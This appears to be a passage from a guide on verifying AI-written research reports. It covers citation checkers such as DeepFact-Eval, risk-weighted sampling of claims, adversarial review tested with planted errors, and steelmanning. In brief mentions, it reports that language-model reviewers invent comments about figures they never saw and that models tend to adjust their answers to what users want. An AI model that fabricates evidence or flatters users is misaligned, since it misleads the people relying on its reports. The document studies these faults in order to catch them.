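| Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding (Haque and colleagues) | No, the page does not mention the number of shares | Yes | Replace the citation |
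| Earlier research proposed training a dedicated model to grade long texts (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | No, according to the expert who checked it | Change the claim |
| (a) "Output per worker rose 20%" (invented) | No, the survey gives a share of staff | Unknown | Rewrite to match the survey |
| (d) "Sick leave fell by two thirds" (invented) | Yes | Yes, on the evidence found | None |

The claim about grading long texts is the hardest of these to catch. The report cited a paper that does describe earlier work as proposing a model for this task. But the expert who checked the earlier work found that the researchers had used existing language models as judges and had not trained one for the purpose. DeepFact-Eval checked only the cited paper and passed the claim. When a source only describes someone else's finding, the checker should open the original.

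A citation can represent its source accurately and still rest on old evidence. SciFact, a standard test set for scientific fact-checking, includes the claim that ADHD drugs do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study behind it did find no increase, but Huang and colleagues point to newer studies with longer follow-up that report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Those studies cover a broader range of illness, so they qualify the older claim more than they refute it. Still, a report that cited only the older study would give readers an incomplete picture, and checking the citation would not reveal the omission.

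A source can contain a claim and still be weak evidence for it. One report in the Haque study cited a post on the social network X for a figure on Amazon's advertising growth. The post may well have been accurate, but a company filing would have been better evidence. Han and colleagues therefore have their program rate each source's reliability separately from whether it contains the claim.

A report that Gemini Deep Research wrote about removing alcohol from wine contains a real example of fault (a) from the invented report. It described a machine called a spinning cone column, which it claimed works in two stages, at 26–32 °C and 35–45 °C, and recovers all of the aroma. The study it cited was about a different technology, GoLo, which runs continuously, has no moving parts and operates under other conditions. Like the survey in (a), the study was real and on the right subject, but the report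 applied its evidence to the wrong technology.

A reviewer who opens the survey for (a) finds that 20% is a share of staff. The survey never measured output, so the verdict on the report's sentence is "not enough material". If the sentence had read "The survey found that output per worker rose 20%", the survey would contradict it, because that is a claim about what the survey found. Either version has to be replaced with a sentence the survey supports, such as "20% of staff said that their output had improved."

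For (d), the reviewer finds the figure in the source, then confirms that it refers to sick leave and to the same firms and period. If it does, and a search finds no equally credible source that contradicts it, the claim is supported. The size of the fall was a good reason to look up the figure, but it is not a reason to keep objecting once the figure has been confirmed.

Checking citations would help less with the other two faults. A careful checker could mark (b), the conclusion about the whole economy, as partly supported at best, because the evidence comes from 40 volunteer firms and supports a statement about those firms. A checker who searched the wider literature for evidence on the report's main conclusion might find the missing trial in (c), but one who opened only the cited sources would not.

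### How DeepFact-Eval searches beyond the citation

DeepFact-Eval does that wider search automatically. Its method has five steps:

1. It reads the whole report to establish what the claim means in context.
2. It writes several broad search queries meant to cover the relevant literature from different angles.
3. It runs the queries through Google, and a language model summarises each document that it retrieves.
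4. It writes detailed questions for each document, to extract facts that the claim depends on and the summary left out.
5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, and if its budget allows, it returns to step 2. Otherwise it gives a verdict with reasons.

In the published tests, the program could run at most two rounds of up to five queries each and kept no more than 40 sources.

Earlier checkers such as SAFE and VeriScore read less. They break a text into small facts, search the web for each one, and compare it with the snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result. FIRE works similarly but can search again when its confidence is low. Snippets work well for a claim such as a person's date of birth, which many pages state in one sentence.

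Many claims in a research report combine several sources, so no page states them in one sentence. One report claimed that exact-match scoring, which is common for short answers, becomes less suitable as answers grow longer. DeepFact-Eval split this claim into two parts and found some papers that use exact matching for short answers, and others in which similar word-overlap scores agreed poorly with human judgements of long answers. Together these papers support the claim, but a program looking for a matching snippet could easily have missed this support.

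Short extracts can also mislead in the other direction. SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract behind the label reports no convincing association for common variants of the gene, but also reports that one rare mutation was more frequent among patients than among other women (0.7% against 0.4%). Geneticists generally regard CHEK2 as a risk gene. Someone who read only the finding on common variants would agree with the label.

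### How accurate the verifiers are

Huang and colleagues compared the verifiers on the 621 test claims in DeepFact-Bench. All but the last row of the table used GPT-4.1.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Unsupported claims caught (approximate) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | 80% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 42% | 60% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | 20% | $0.18 |
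| DeepFact-Eval, groups of ten | 76.3% | 11% | 55% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 12% | 75% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | 80% | not given |

The published precision and recall figures measure how well a verifier recognises supported claims, but a reviewer mostly wants to know how many unsupported ones it catches. The fourth column is calculated from those figures, which imply that about 61% of the test claims were supported. Its values are rounded to the nearest five points because the published numbers are slightly inconsistent.

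A program that passed every claim would therefore score about 61%. FIRE, the most accurate of the snippet-based checkers, scored less than that. GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent that the team repurposed as a verifier, did only eight points better.

FIRE and GPT-Researcher make opposite errors. Snippet-based checkers tend to answer "unsupported" when their search finds no match, so they raise many false alarms. FIRE flagged 42% of the sound claims. A surprising but correct figure like (d) could be wrongly flagged if only one source reported it. GPT-Researcher almost never flagged a sound claim, but it passed roughly four out of five unsupported ones because it accepted documents on the right topic as support. It might well pass (a) for the same reason. A larger search budget raised the cost to $0.28 a claim, and accuracy slipped to 68.3%.

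DeepFact-Eval's questions about details are meant to prevent that mistake. The method scored about 15 points higher than GPT-Researcher, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 23 points, which is wide because the test claims came from only 15 reports. Its score also depended on the model, with 81.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.5% for Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model. Developers have since released stronger models, and the gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 suggests that the same method would do better with a current one.

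The benchmark may favour DeepFact-Eval. The original labels came from specialists, who got only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers right when working alone. Huang and colleagues therefore let programs challenge the labels and asked the specialists to rule on each challenge. DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in two of the three rounds. The specialists were told to accept a change only if its evidence was stronger, but the final labels may still lean towards the sources that DeepFact-Eval tends to find. About half of the unsupported claims were planted errors, which may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

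Results on three older test sets are less exposed to this problem. DeepFact-Eval agreed with the existing label on 84.6% of SciFact claims, 82.0% of a Factcheck-Bench sample, and only 55% of a sample from ExpertQA, which contains chatbot answers to specialists' questions. Huang and colleagues argue that many of the disagreements came from mistaken labels. On ExpertQA, experts who saw neither answer agreed with the program in 28 of 30 disputed cases. The evidence from SciFact is weaker. The abstract did not support the label in 12 of 29 disputes, but in the ten other disputes that experts could settle, they preferred the program's explanation only four times.

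### The cost of a full check

Checking a 200-claim report with DeepFact-Eval one claim at a time would cost $232 (200 × $1.16) at OpenAI's December 2025 prices. Checking related claims together in groups of ten would cost $42 (200 × $0.21), but accuracy falls from 83.4% to 76.3%. On claims like those in the benchmark, the number of wrong verdicts would rise from about 33 to about 47.

Accuracy falls mostly because the program misses more errors when it checks claims in groups. Suppose that 20 of the 200 claims are wrong and that the program performs as it did on the benchmark. Checking claims singly would find about 15 of the errors and raise about 21 false alarms. Checking them in groups of ten would find about 11 and raise about 20. Single checking therefore costs $190 more and finds about four more errors. That is cheap for a report that will guide a large decision, but probably too expensive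 for background reading. Checking in groups of five is a compromise that costs $60 and has 77.9% accuracy.

Checking claims only against the sources the report cites costs far less. Han and colleagues put the price at $0.95 per 1,000 claims with GPT-5 mini, or about 19 cents for 200, not counting claim extraction. Their program saves money by checking claims that cite the same page together and by giving the model only the passages most relevant to each claim. Grouping claims by page cut the cost from $12.84 to $3.46 per 1,000. Unlike the grouping in DeepFact-Eval, it did not reduce accuracy, perhaps because all the claims in a group needed the same document.

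The cheap check still makes many mistakes. Two people checked 100 claims by hand and found 82 supported and 5 unsupported. The program's verdicts matched theirs on 77% of those 87 claims, whereas marking every claim as supported would have scored 94%. Since only five claims were unsupported, at least three-quarters of its 20 or so mistakes were false alarms. It scored higher, at 88.5%, on a larger set that included claims altered to make them false. Its low price makes it a sensible first pass over every cited claim, provided that someone checks the source before changing anything it flags.

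These prices exclude human time, which is usually the larger cost. Huang and colleagues found that settling a single difficult claim could take hours.

### Choosing which claims to check

When a full check would take too long, the checker needs a sample, and the most useful sample is not an even one. Huang and colleagues choose claims by importance and by risk. Importance runs from 5 to 1:

- 5: the main conclusion would fail without this claim
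- 4: key evidence for a level 5 claim
- 3: secondary evidence or helpful background
- 2: minor context
- 1: irrelevant or redundant

Each level gets a share of the sample. In one example, 40% of the sampled claims come from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1. A reviewer with time for 40 claims would check 16 from level 5, 14 from level 4, 8 from level 3 and 2 from level 2. If a level has too few claims to fill its share, the reviewer checks more from the other levels.

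Risk decides which claims to draw within a level. An automatic checker first labels every claim. A claim that it passes gets a weight of 1, and a claim that it doubts gets a larger weight, *ρ*. The chance of drawing claim *j* first is its weight divided by the total weight of its level:

Pr(*j*) = *w*<sub>*j*</sub> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub>

Suppose level 4 contains 50 claims, the automatic checker doubts 10 of them, and *ρ* is 3. The total weight is 40 × 1 + 10 × 3 = 70, so the first claim drawn has a 30 in 70 (43%) chance of being a doubted one, although doubted claims make up only 20% of the level. The other claims still have a reasonable chance of being drawn, which is important because the checker can be wrong. The checker that Huang and colleagues used for this purpose scored 68.8% on their benchmark.

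A reviewer without such a program can judge a claim's risk by its type. In the reports that Haque and colleagues checked, the cited sources supported numerical claims less often than descriptive ones for all four systems. For Perplexity, they supported 73.7% of numerical claims and 88.7% of descriptive ones.

In the four-day-week report, the conclusion about the economy is a level 5 claim, and (a) is level 4 or 5. Both would probably enter the sample. The sick-leave claim is level 3 at most, but it carries some extra risk because it includes a number.

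A sample chosen this way will have a higher error rate than the report as a whole, so the reviewer needs a second sample, drawn at random, to estimate the overall rate. If 30 random claims are all correct, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the report's claims are wrong, assuming no mistakes in the checking. A 200-claim report could still contain almost 20 errors.

In Wu and colleagues' system, a language model (GPT-5.5) judges research reports and requests a check during the review when a claim could affect its judgement. A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, opens the cited sources and then makes a limited search for others. One check lowered the wine report's evidence score from 4 to 3 out of 5. Another raised a score from 4 to 5, after official documentation confirmed a technical explanation that the judge had doubted. A third found that a report had relied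 on an article published in September 2024. The task allowed only research from before May of that year, so the article was ineligible even if the claim and its citation were sound.

Wu and colleagues also compared the system's overall preferences between pairs of reports with those of human judges. The two agreed on 69 of 80 pairs, whether or not the system received the results of the checks. A single bad citation rarely changes which of two reports is better, so this comparison is a poor test of whether the checks find errors. It does suggest that someone only choosing between two reports needs far fewer checks than someone relying on a particular figure.

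## Adversarial review: assigning a reviewer to find errors

In an adversarial review, the reviewer looks for errors anywhere in the report, including inconsistencies between its parts, such as a summary that contradicts the results or a total that doesn't match its table. An evidence check can miss these because it examines claims one at a time.

### Procedure

1. Choose a reviewer who did not write the report. A reviewing model should start in a new conversation, with the report and its sources but without the writer's notes, which may contain the same mistakes.
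2. Write a list of error types to look for. For a research report, these might be citations that don't support their sentences, wrong calculations, figures that disagree with each other, conclusions broader than the evidence, and statements that conflict with another part of the report.
3. Read one passage at a time. Keep notes on the definitions, figures and main claims so far, and compare each new passage with them.
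4. For every criticism, record the exact passage, the reason it is wrong, and evidence that someone else can check.
5. Reread the surrounding text, drop any criticism that it answers, and merge duplicates.

The reviewer should also be free to report that a passage contains no errors. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds none may invent one.

Step 4 matters most when the reviewer is a language model. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two models the text of papers without the figures, and half of the reviews described figures the models never received. An adjudicator who had to find a quoted passage for each comment would quickly catch many such inventions.

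The table shows four criticisms that a reviewer might make of the invented four-day-week report.

| Passage | Reason given | Evidence given | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "output per worker rose 20%" | The survey measured a share of staff, not output | The survey's results: 20% of staff said that their output had improved | Useful |
| (b) the conclusion about the whole economy | The firms volunteered, and there was no comparison group | The cited source's account of how the 40 firms joined | Useful |
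| (d) "sick leave fell by two thirds" | A fall this large is implausible | None | False alarm |
| None | The methodology could be more rigorous | None | Useless |

Nobody could show that the complaint about rigour is right or wrong, so an editor can't act on it. The criticism of the sick-leave figure looks more professional because it quotes a sentence and gives a reason, but the reason is only the reviewer's surprise.

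The procedure is weakest on (c), because nothing in the text would prompt a reviewer to look for the missing trial unless they already knew about it.

### Tests with planted errors

Asking a language model to find errors can work better than asking it for a review. In 2023, Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah constructed 13 papers, each with a deliberate error, and gave them to language models. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Shah co-wrote, reports that models such as GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked to review the paper but did better when asked specifically to find errors.

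Alharbi made a similar comparison with 145 errors in 55 conference submissions. Adding one sentence to the prompt, an instruction to cross-check the paper (for example, by comparing numbers in the abstract with the results), raised the share of errors found from 12.1% to 22.2%. The instruction is easy to add, but the models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, both now old) still missed 78% of the errors.

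Both studies used planted errors. In a typical test, a language model alters passages in a published paper to make them wrong, and the researchers discard any alterations that are harmless or that are obvious typos. They then run the reviewer on the altered paper and calculate its recall, the share of planted errors it reports. They couldn't calculate recall for an ordinary paper because nobody has a complete list of its errors.

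The most detailed test so far is by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review), half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Almost every altered copy contained one error of each of four types:

- **Citations:** a cited probability of 14.3% became 16.5%, or an upper limit became a lower limit.
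- **Numbers:** a paper advertised a 200-fold speed-up from 13 hours to 4 minutes, and the 4 became a 6.
- **Mathematics:** a plus sign in an equation became a minus sign.
- **General issues:** the abstract contradicted the body, or the conclusion extended a result from one situation to all situations.

The researchers graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. They compared twelve reviewing systems, including Skepthical, which they had built themselves.

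One weakness of these tests is that the planted errors aren't always errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked 40 of theirs by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous, so even a perfect reviewer might not score 100%.

Models may also be unusually good at finding errors that models wrote. In *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), models were often more precise on errors they had planted themselves. Xi and colleagues removed that advantage by discarding any error that could be found by the model that wrote it. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors passed the filters, so the test is much harder than one with unfiltered errors.

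A language model usually judges whether the reviewer found the error, and the choice of model can change the score a great deal. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) had two models judge the same list of problems reported by OpenAI's o3. The share of papers in which o3 was judged to have found the known error was 80.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 50.2% with o3 judging its own output. In one case, the known error was in equation 13, and a reviewer had criticised an equation without giving its number. Gemini's output described it as "extremely likely" that they were the same equation.

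Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three judges from different companies and took the majority verdict. One of the researchers also judged every detection for one paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published rates may be slightly too high.

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that writers make. Zhang and Abernethy avoided this problem by using 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint site arXiv after finding and describing a serious error. When o3 could list up to five problems per paper, it found the authors' error in 48.2% of cases, counting only those on which both judges agreed. These errors occurred naturally but aren't typical, because each was serious enough to make the authors withdraw the paper and about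 half of the papers were in mathematics.

GPT-5 scored very differently on two of these tests. Xi and colleagues tested it on 713 altered papers, where it located 39.1% of the planted errors when allowed ten guesses per paper and 9.0% when allowed one. Tu and colleagues planted more than ten errors in each paper, and GPT-5 found 51.4% of them in a single reading. Newer systems have scored above 70% on other tests, but because the tests differ, the rise from 39% to 70% doesn't measure how much the models improved. All of these tests used papers by human authors, and none has been repeated on AI-written reports.

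### What detailed instructions add

Zubeldia and colleagues tested three sets of instructions. The shortest was one sentence asking for a referee report, which is close to "review this". A 471-word version listed the four types of error with a brief example of each. The longest was 5,946 words long and explained how to look for these errors. The table shows the share of planted errors that each model found in a single call, without tools.

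| Model | Papers | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Machine learning | 43.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 63.9% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machine learning | 11.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% |

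Most of the gain came from the list of error types. For Claude on the astrophysics papers, the other 5,000 or so words of the long instructions added less than one percentage point. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the long instructions than with the short list, although they reduced its false alarms. On these papers, only Gemini gained more from the long instructions than from the list.

The long instructions significantly improved on the short list only for general issues, where detection rose by 14 percentage points, averaged over the three models on astrophysics papers. The long instructions told the reviewer to check separately for sweeping generalisations and to match every mention of a result with a table, figure or finding in the paper. A check for sweeping generalisations targets errors like (b), so it is worth adding to the list for a research report.

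The model mattered even more than the instructions. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found five times as many astrophysics errors as Gemini. It also outperformed Claude, which had the full instructions. Newer models have since overtaken all three and may need less guidance.

### What tools add

A reviewer with tools can recalculate a total or open a cited paper instead of relying on memory. Zubeldia and colleagues tested this by running the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This setup let the model run Python programs, read files and download papers from arXiv.

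With the full instructions, these tools raised error detection on astrophysics papers from 53.3% to 61.0%. The gain came from errors a program can check. Detection of numerical errors rose from 79.1% to 91.1%, and detection of mathematical errors rose from 55.0% to 71.4%. The tools made no significant difference on the machine-learning papers, which contain fewer equations.

Tools didn't help an agent that had only the one-sentence request. On the astrophysics papers, it read each paper and replied without writing any multi-line programs. It found fewer errors (28.8%) than the same model without tools (36.7%). With the full instructions, the agent wrote 21 such programs, but it still never downloaded a cited paper.

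Skepthical always checks important citations against the cited papers. It divides the review among several models, one of which picks out important statements that depend on citations. It then downloads the cited papers, and another model compares each statement with the paper it cites. Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors planted in astrophysics papers. The next best result was 28.9%, from GPT-5.5 with the 471-word instructions and no access to the cited papers.

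This advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, where Skepthical found 53.3% of the citation errors, while Claude and GPT-5.5 each found 57.8% from memory when they had the full instructions. This was partly because the errors were easier to spot. A classification by Claude suggests that someone familiar with the field could have caught 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors without opening the cited paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. But the two models also did better than in astrophysics on errors that required the cited paper, probably because they had learned more of the machine-learning literature.

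Skepthical handles numbers more cautiously than Claude Code. Two models separately extract numerical statements, and the system keeps only those both agree on. A third model then rereads the quoted passage to confirm the number, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. This keeps misread numbers from causing false criticisms, but the code doesn't check any statement that either model misses. Skepthical found 80.0% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, 11 percentage points less than Claude Code.

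Overall, Skepthical found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors, barely more than the 68.9% that GPT-5.5 found with the 471-word list. It cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, whereas a single call with the full instructions averaged $0.55 and two minutes. For a report, the extra expense is easier to justify when the reviewer must check unfamiliar sources than when it mainly looks for contradictions in the text.

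### Reading one passage at a time

OpenAIReview, an open-source system that Nguyen and colleagues tested, follows step 3 of the procedure closely. It splits a paper into passages of up to about 8,000 characters and reviews them in order. For each passage, the model also receives the five passages before it, the two after it, and a running summary of the paper's definitions, equations, assumptions and main claims. A separate call updates the summary after every passage. A final call merges comments about the same problem.

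Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, and ran the most expensive models on 24 of them. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors when asked to review a whole paper in one go, and 71.6% within OpenAIReview. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 54.3% to 68.1%, and a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 31.0% to 55.8%.

The improvement depended on the type of error. The table gives GPT-5.5's results.

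| Planted error | Whole paper at once | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or misread result | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False statement | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Broken reasoning in a proof | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small change to an equation | 45.8% | 47.3% |

A reviewer can often spot a changed sign within one equation, so a summary of earlier sections adds little. But the reviewer may notice a misread result only by comparing a sentence with something several pages earlier. Most errors in research reports are in the prose, so this method should suit them better than it suits mathematical papers. On the three mathematics papers, GPT-5.5 did worse within OpenAIReview (62.1%) than when it reviewed the whole paper at once (79.3%).

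The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the running summary, because OpenAIReview also uses different instructions and produces many more comments. On a separate set of conference papers, GPT-5.5 made about 22 comments on each of the weaker papers when it ran within OpenAIReview, but about 7 when it reviewed the whole paper at once. A reviewer that makes three times as many criticisms will probably find more errors even if its judgement is no better. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure precision in the planted-error test.

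Tu and colleagues provide more direct evidence for giving the reviewer a summary. GPT-5's coverage of planted errors rose from 51.4% in a single reading to about 62% when it reviewed each section separately with a shared summary of the whole paper. In another part of the study, models found fewer errors without the summary, and the drop was largest for errors that required comparing distant sections. Errors in the abstract were the hardest to find, and exaggerated claims were harder to find than plain contradictions. A report's own summary is therefore worth rereading at the end, when the reviewer has notes on everything it is supposed to summarise.

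### Measuring and reducing false alarms

Planted errors are a poor way to measure false alarms, because a reviewer that criticises a passage the researchers didn't alter may have found a mistake in the original paper. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore also ran every reviewer on clean copies of the papers and assessed each criticism separately. They used code to check the numerical criticisms and algebra software to help check the mathematical ones. They had models compare the citation criticisms with the cited papers and vote on the general issues.

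On the clean astrophysics papers, Skepthical made 106 criticisms, and the assessment found 2.8% of them clearly false. With the full instructions, the rates for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were 5.2%, 3.4% and 5.6%. On machine-learning papers, their rates rose to 11.5%, 13.0% and 22.7%, while Skepthical's was 4.0%. Half of all false alarms were criticisms of mathematics. Only about 3% of criticisms of general issues were clearly false.

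The other 95% or so of criticisms were not necessarily correct. The researchers first removed criticisms that were tentative or open to interpretation, and they counted ambiguous ones separately from false ones. The judges also agreed much less about whether a general criticism was false than about whether a reviewer had found a planted error. Zhang and Abernethy used a stricter measure, counting a criticism as correct only if both judges confirmed it, and found that o3's precision was only 29.5%. Part of that gap comes from o3 being an older model, and part from criticisms that nobody could settle either way.

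A higher percentage of false criticisms can also come with less work for the adjudicator. On machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 131 criticisms with the one-sentence request, of which 12 (9.2%) were false. With the full instructions, it made 69, of which 9 (13.0%) were false, so an adjudicator would have had fewer criticisms to read and fewer false ones to reject.

Users' complaints give a different view of the problem. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and users voted on 690 of its 27,587 comments. They liked 407 and disliked 283. A language model then assigned a likely reason to each dislike:

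- 38.5% of the disliked comments were false alarms.
- 17.3% were trivial.
- 15.2% asked for detail that the paper could reasonably leave out.
- 22.3% were correct, but the user rejected them anyway.
- Most of the rest came from errors in converting the file to text.

Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so we can't calculate an overall false-alarm rate from these figures. But they show that a reviewer can waste an author's time without being wrong. For a report, giving the reviewer the original text instead of a scanned or converted file would be an easy way to reduce the last category.

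OpenAIReview's instructions are already meant to prevent many of these complaints. They require the model to work out what the author meant and check whether the surrounding text answers a concern before raising it. They also rule out complaints about formatting, trivial points and terms that the paper may define later, allow the model to return an empty list, and state today's date. The date could be especially useful for reviewing a research report, because the model might otherwise think that an event after its training data ended was made up. A reviewer of reports also needs an instruction not to criticise a claim merely for being surprising, which would remove the false alarm about (d).

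Nguyen and colleagues did not test these exclusions separately, but results from Skepthical's instructions suggest that such details can help. On astrophysics papers, between 17% and 27% of the three models' criticisms were clearly false with the 471-word list, compared with 3% to 6% with the full instructions. The full instructions brought no such improvement on machine-learning papers. A short list of error types is a good start, but a model can raise many more false alarms if it isn't also told how to verify what it finds.

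Limiting the number of criticisms also raises precision but lowers recall. Tu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro single sections containing about one planted error each. With no limit on how many errors it could report, it found 75.4% of the planted errors, but only 27.3% of its criticisms matched one. When it could report only the error it was most confident about, it found 48.0%, and 53.8% of its criticisms matched. An adjudicator with time to check everything can accept the longer list, but an author with an hour to spare may do better with the shorter one.

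### Citation errors and unsupported claims

Of the four types of error that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, citation errors are the most like the unsupported claims in AI-written reports. They were harder for almost every system to detect than the other types. On astrophysics papers, the ten systems that found a meaningful number of errors caught an average of 24.3% of the blatant citation errors and 8.7% of the subtle ones, such as a slightly changed figure or a dropped qualification.

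This makes the overall detection rates too optimistic for a research report. Citation errors made up only about a quarter of the planted errors, but they may be a much larger share of the errors in a report an AI system assembled from web pages. With the full instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61.3% of all astrophysics errors but only 18.2% of the citation errors. If most of a report's errors were citation errors, a reviewer working from the text alone could miss most of them and still produce a long list of sensible criticisms.

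Opening the sources helps only with the claims that the reviewer chooses to check. Skepthical missed 24 of the 45 citation errors in the astrophysics papers, mainly because it never selected the claims containing them. It checks one statement for every 10,000 characters of text, up to ten, plus up to three that look suspicious. In a report with 200 claims, that would leave at least 187 unchecked against their sources.

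A reviewer also can't rely on a model's memory, although doing so worked well for machine-learning papers. Reports often cover recent events, company documents or small surveys, such as the one cited for (a), that a model knows little about.

For these reasons, an adversarial review can't replace the claim-by-claim evidence check. It is better to check the important citations first and give the verdicts to the adversarial reviewer, who can then concentrate on calculations, contradictions and overstated conclusions. If one reviewer does both jobs, the instructions should specify which sources to open and require a sentence copied from each. A program can then search each source for the copied sentence, in case the reviewer made it up. Skepthical does something similar with numerical errors that its code did not check but a model reported. It discards the criticism if the quoted words are not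 in the paper.

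## Steelmanning: stating the strongest case before criticising

A reviewer looking for errors can end up criticising a claim the report never made. Steelmanning guards against this by having the reviewer restate a position in its strongest form before judging it. The name is the reverse of "straw man", an easily refuted version of someone's view. Reviewers can use the method on the report's own claims, or on a rival conclusion that the report rejects or ignores.

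### The principle of charity

Steelmanning is close to the principle of charity, a philosophical rule for interpreting what other people say. In *A New Approach to Charity*, the philosopher Trudy Govier traces the principle to a 1959 article by Neil Wilson. Wilson proposed that when it is unclear what a speaker's word refers to, we should choose the referent that makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. O. Quine applied the idea to translation, arguing that a translation that gives people absurd beliefs is probably wrong. Donald Davidson argued that we can't understand other people at all unless we count them right in most matters.

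Textbooks on argument turned the principle into advice for critics. Michael Scriven recommended choosing the best interpretation of a passage over the worst, partly out of fairness and partly because the arguer can easily reword a clumsy argument to escape an objection. Jonathan Adler gave a reason closer to a reviewer's, which is that a stronger version of an argument is a more severe test, so an objection that succeeds against it is more likely to reflect a real failure.

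Govier distinguishes strong charity from moderate charity. A reader using strong charity makes an argument as rational as possible, even when its wording suggests otherwise. Under moderate charity, the reader chooses the most plausible interpretation only when the wording and context support several about equally well. For example, the president of Atomic Energy of Canada said that reactor waste could be stored safely underground. "Safely" could mean with no risk or with a small, acceptable risk, and a reader using moderate charity would choose the second. But when a newspaper columnist listed the survival of nuclear weapons as one of two things that "are certain", a reader who softened that to "likely for some time" would be ignoring the text.

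Govier also warns that people may accept an ambiguous sentence because its weak reading is plausible, then come away believing the strong reading. A reviewer who finds such a sentence should ask for it to be reworded, even if the charitable reading is true.

### Rapoport's rules

The best-known procedure comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. Dennett credits it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, although, according to LSE's *fair comment in academia 2* (2017), Rapoport never explicitly wrote the rules down and Dennett reconstructed them from memory. EMCrit's *Anatol Rapoport’s Rules* lists four steps:

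1. Restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they thank you and wish they had put it that way.
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that are not widely accepted.
3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, Dennett justifies the rules by arguing that hunting for contradictions encourages uncharitable readings. Such readings give the critic an easy target, which is usually irrelevant to the real dispute.

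An AI-written report has no human author to confirm that the reviewer's restatement is fair. Asking the system that wrote it is unreliable, because language models tend to adjust their answers to what users seem to want. Instead, the reviewer can show a second person the restatement and the original passage. The restatement passes if that person can find every part of it in the passage. Step 2 is still useful, because a list of accepted claims stops other reviewers from challenging them again. Step 3 is a courtesy to the author, so the reviewer can skip it.

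### Restating the report's claim

1. Copy the sentence, along with enough of the surrounding text to show what it refers to.
2. Write down the readings that the wording allows.
3. If the context doesn't settle which is right, choose the most plausible.
4. Have someone compare the restatement with the passage.
5. Check the restated claim against its source, and criticise only what fails.

Steelmanning can prevent a mistaken objection, as with feature (d) of the invented four-day-week report, "sick leave fell by two thirds". The sentence is about leave, which staff might take less of for reasons unrelated to their health, such as being able to see the dentist on a free Friday. A hasty reviewer might take it to mean that a shorter week prevents two thirds of all illness, and object that no timetable could do that. On a fair reading the objection fails, because the evidence check has already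 found this figure for these firms in the source.

The same steps don't make (a) defensible. "Output per worker rose 20%" has one ordinary meaning, and it can't be read as "20% of staff said that their output had improved". A reviewer who substituted the second statement for the first would be correcting the report while appearing to interpret it.

### Stating the rival case

In the second use, the reviewer states the strongest case for the conclusion the report did not reach. Unlike a devil's advocate, the reviewer doesn't have to argue that the report is wrong.

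1. Write the rival conclusion in a form that an informed supporter would defend.
2. List the kinds of evidence that supporter would want to cite.
3. Search for each kind.
4. Write the case using only what the search found.
5. Ask someone who holds the view whether it is accurate, or compare it with the text of a source that argues for it.
6. Compare the result with the report, and note any evidence that the report left out.

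An informed sceptic of the invented report would probably say that firms with a four-day week produce about as much per worker as similar firms without one. The best evidence for that would be a study with a comparison group, so the reviewer searches for controlled trials of shorter weeks and finds the one missing from the report, which is fault (c). "A four-day week ruins productivity" would be a poor rival because it is easy to refute and would lead the reviewer to look for disasters instead.

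Step 5 then limits what the reviewer can say about the trial. If the trial lasted six months, the reviewer can cite its text to support "no effect in six months", but not any claim about later years. Without this step, the reviewer could overstate the rival case as badly as the report overstated its own.

### When charity goes too far

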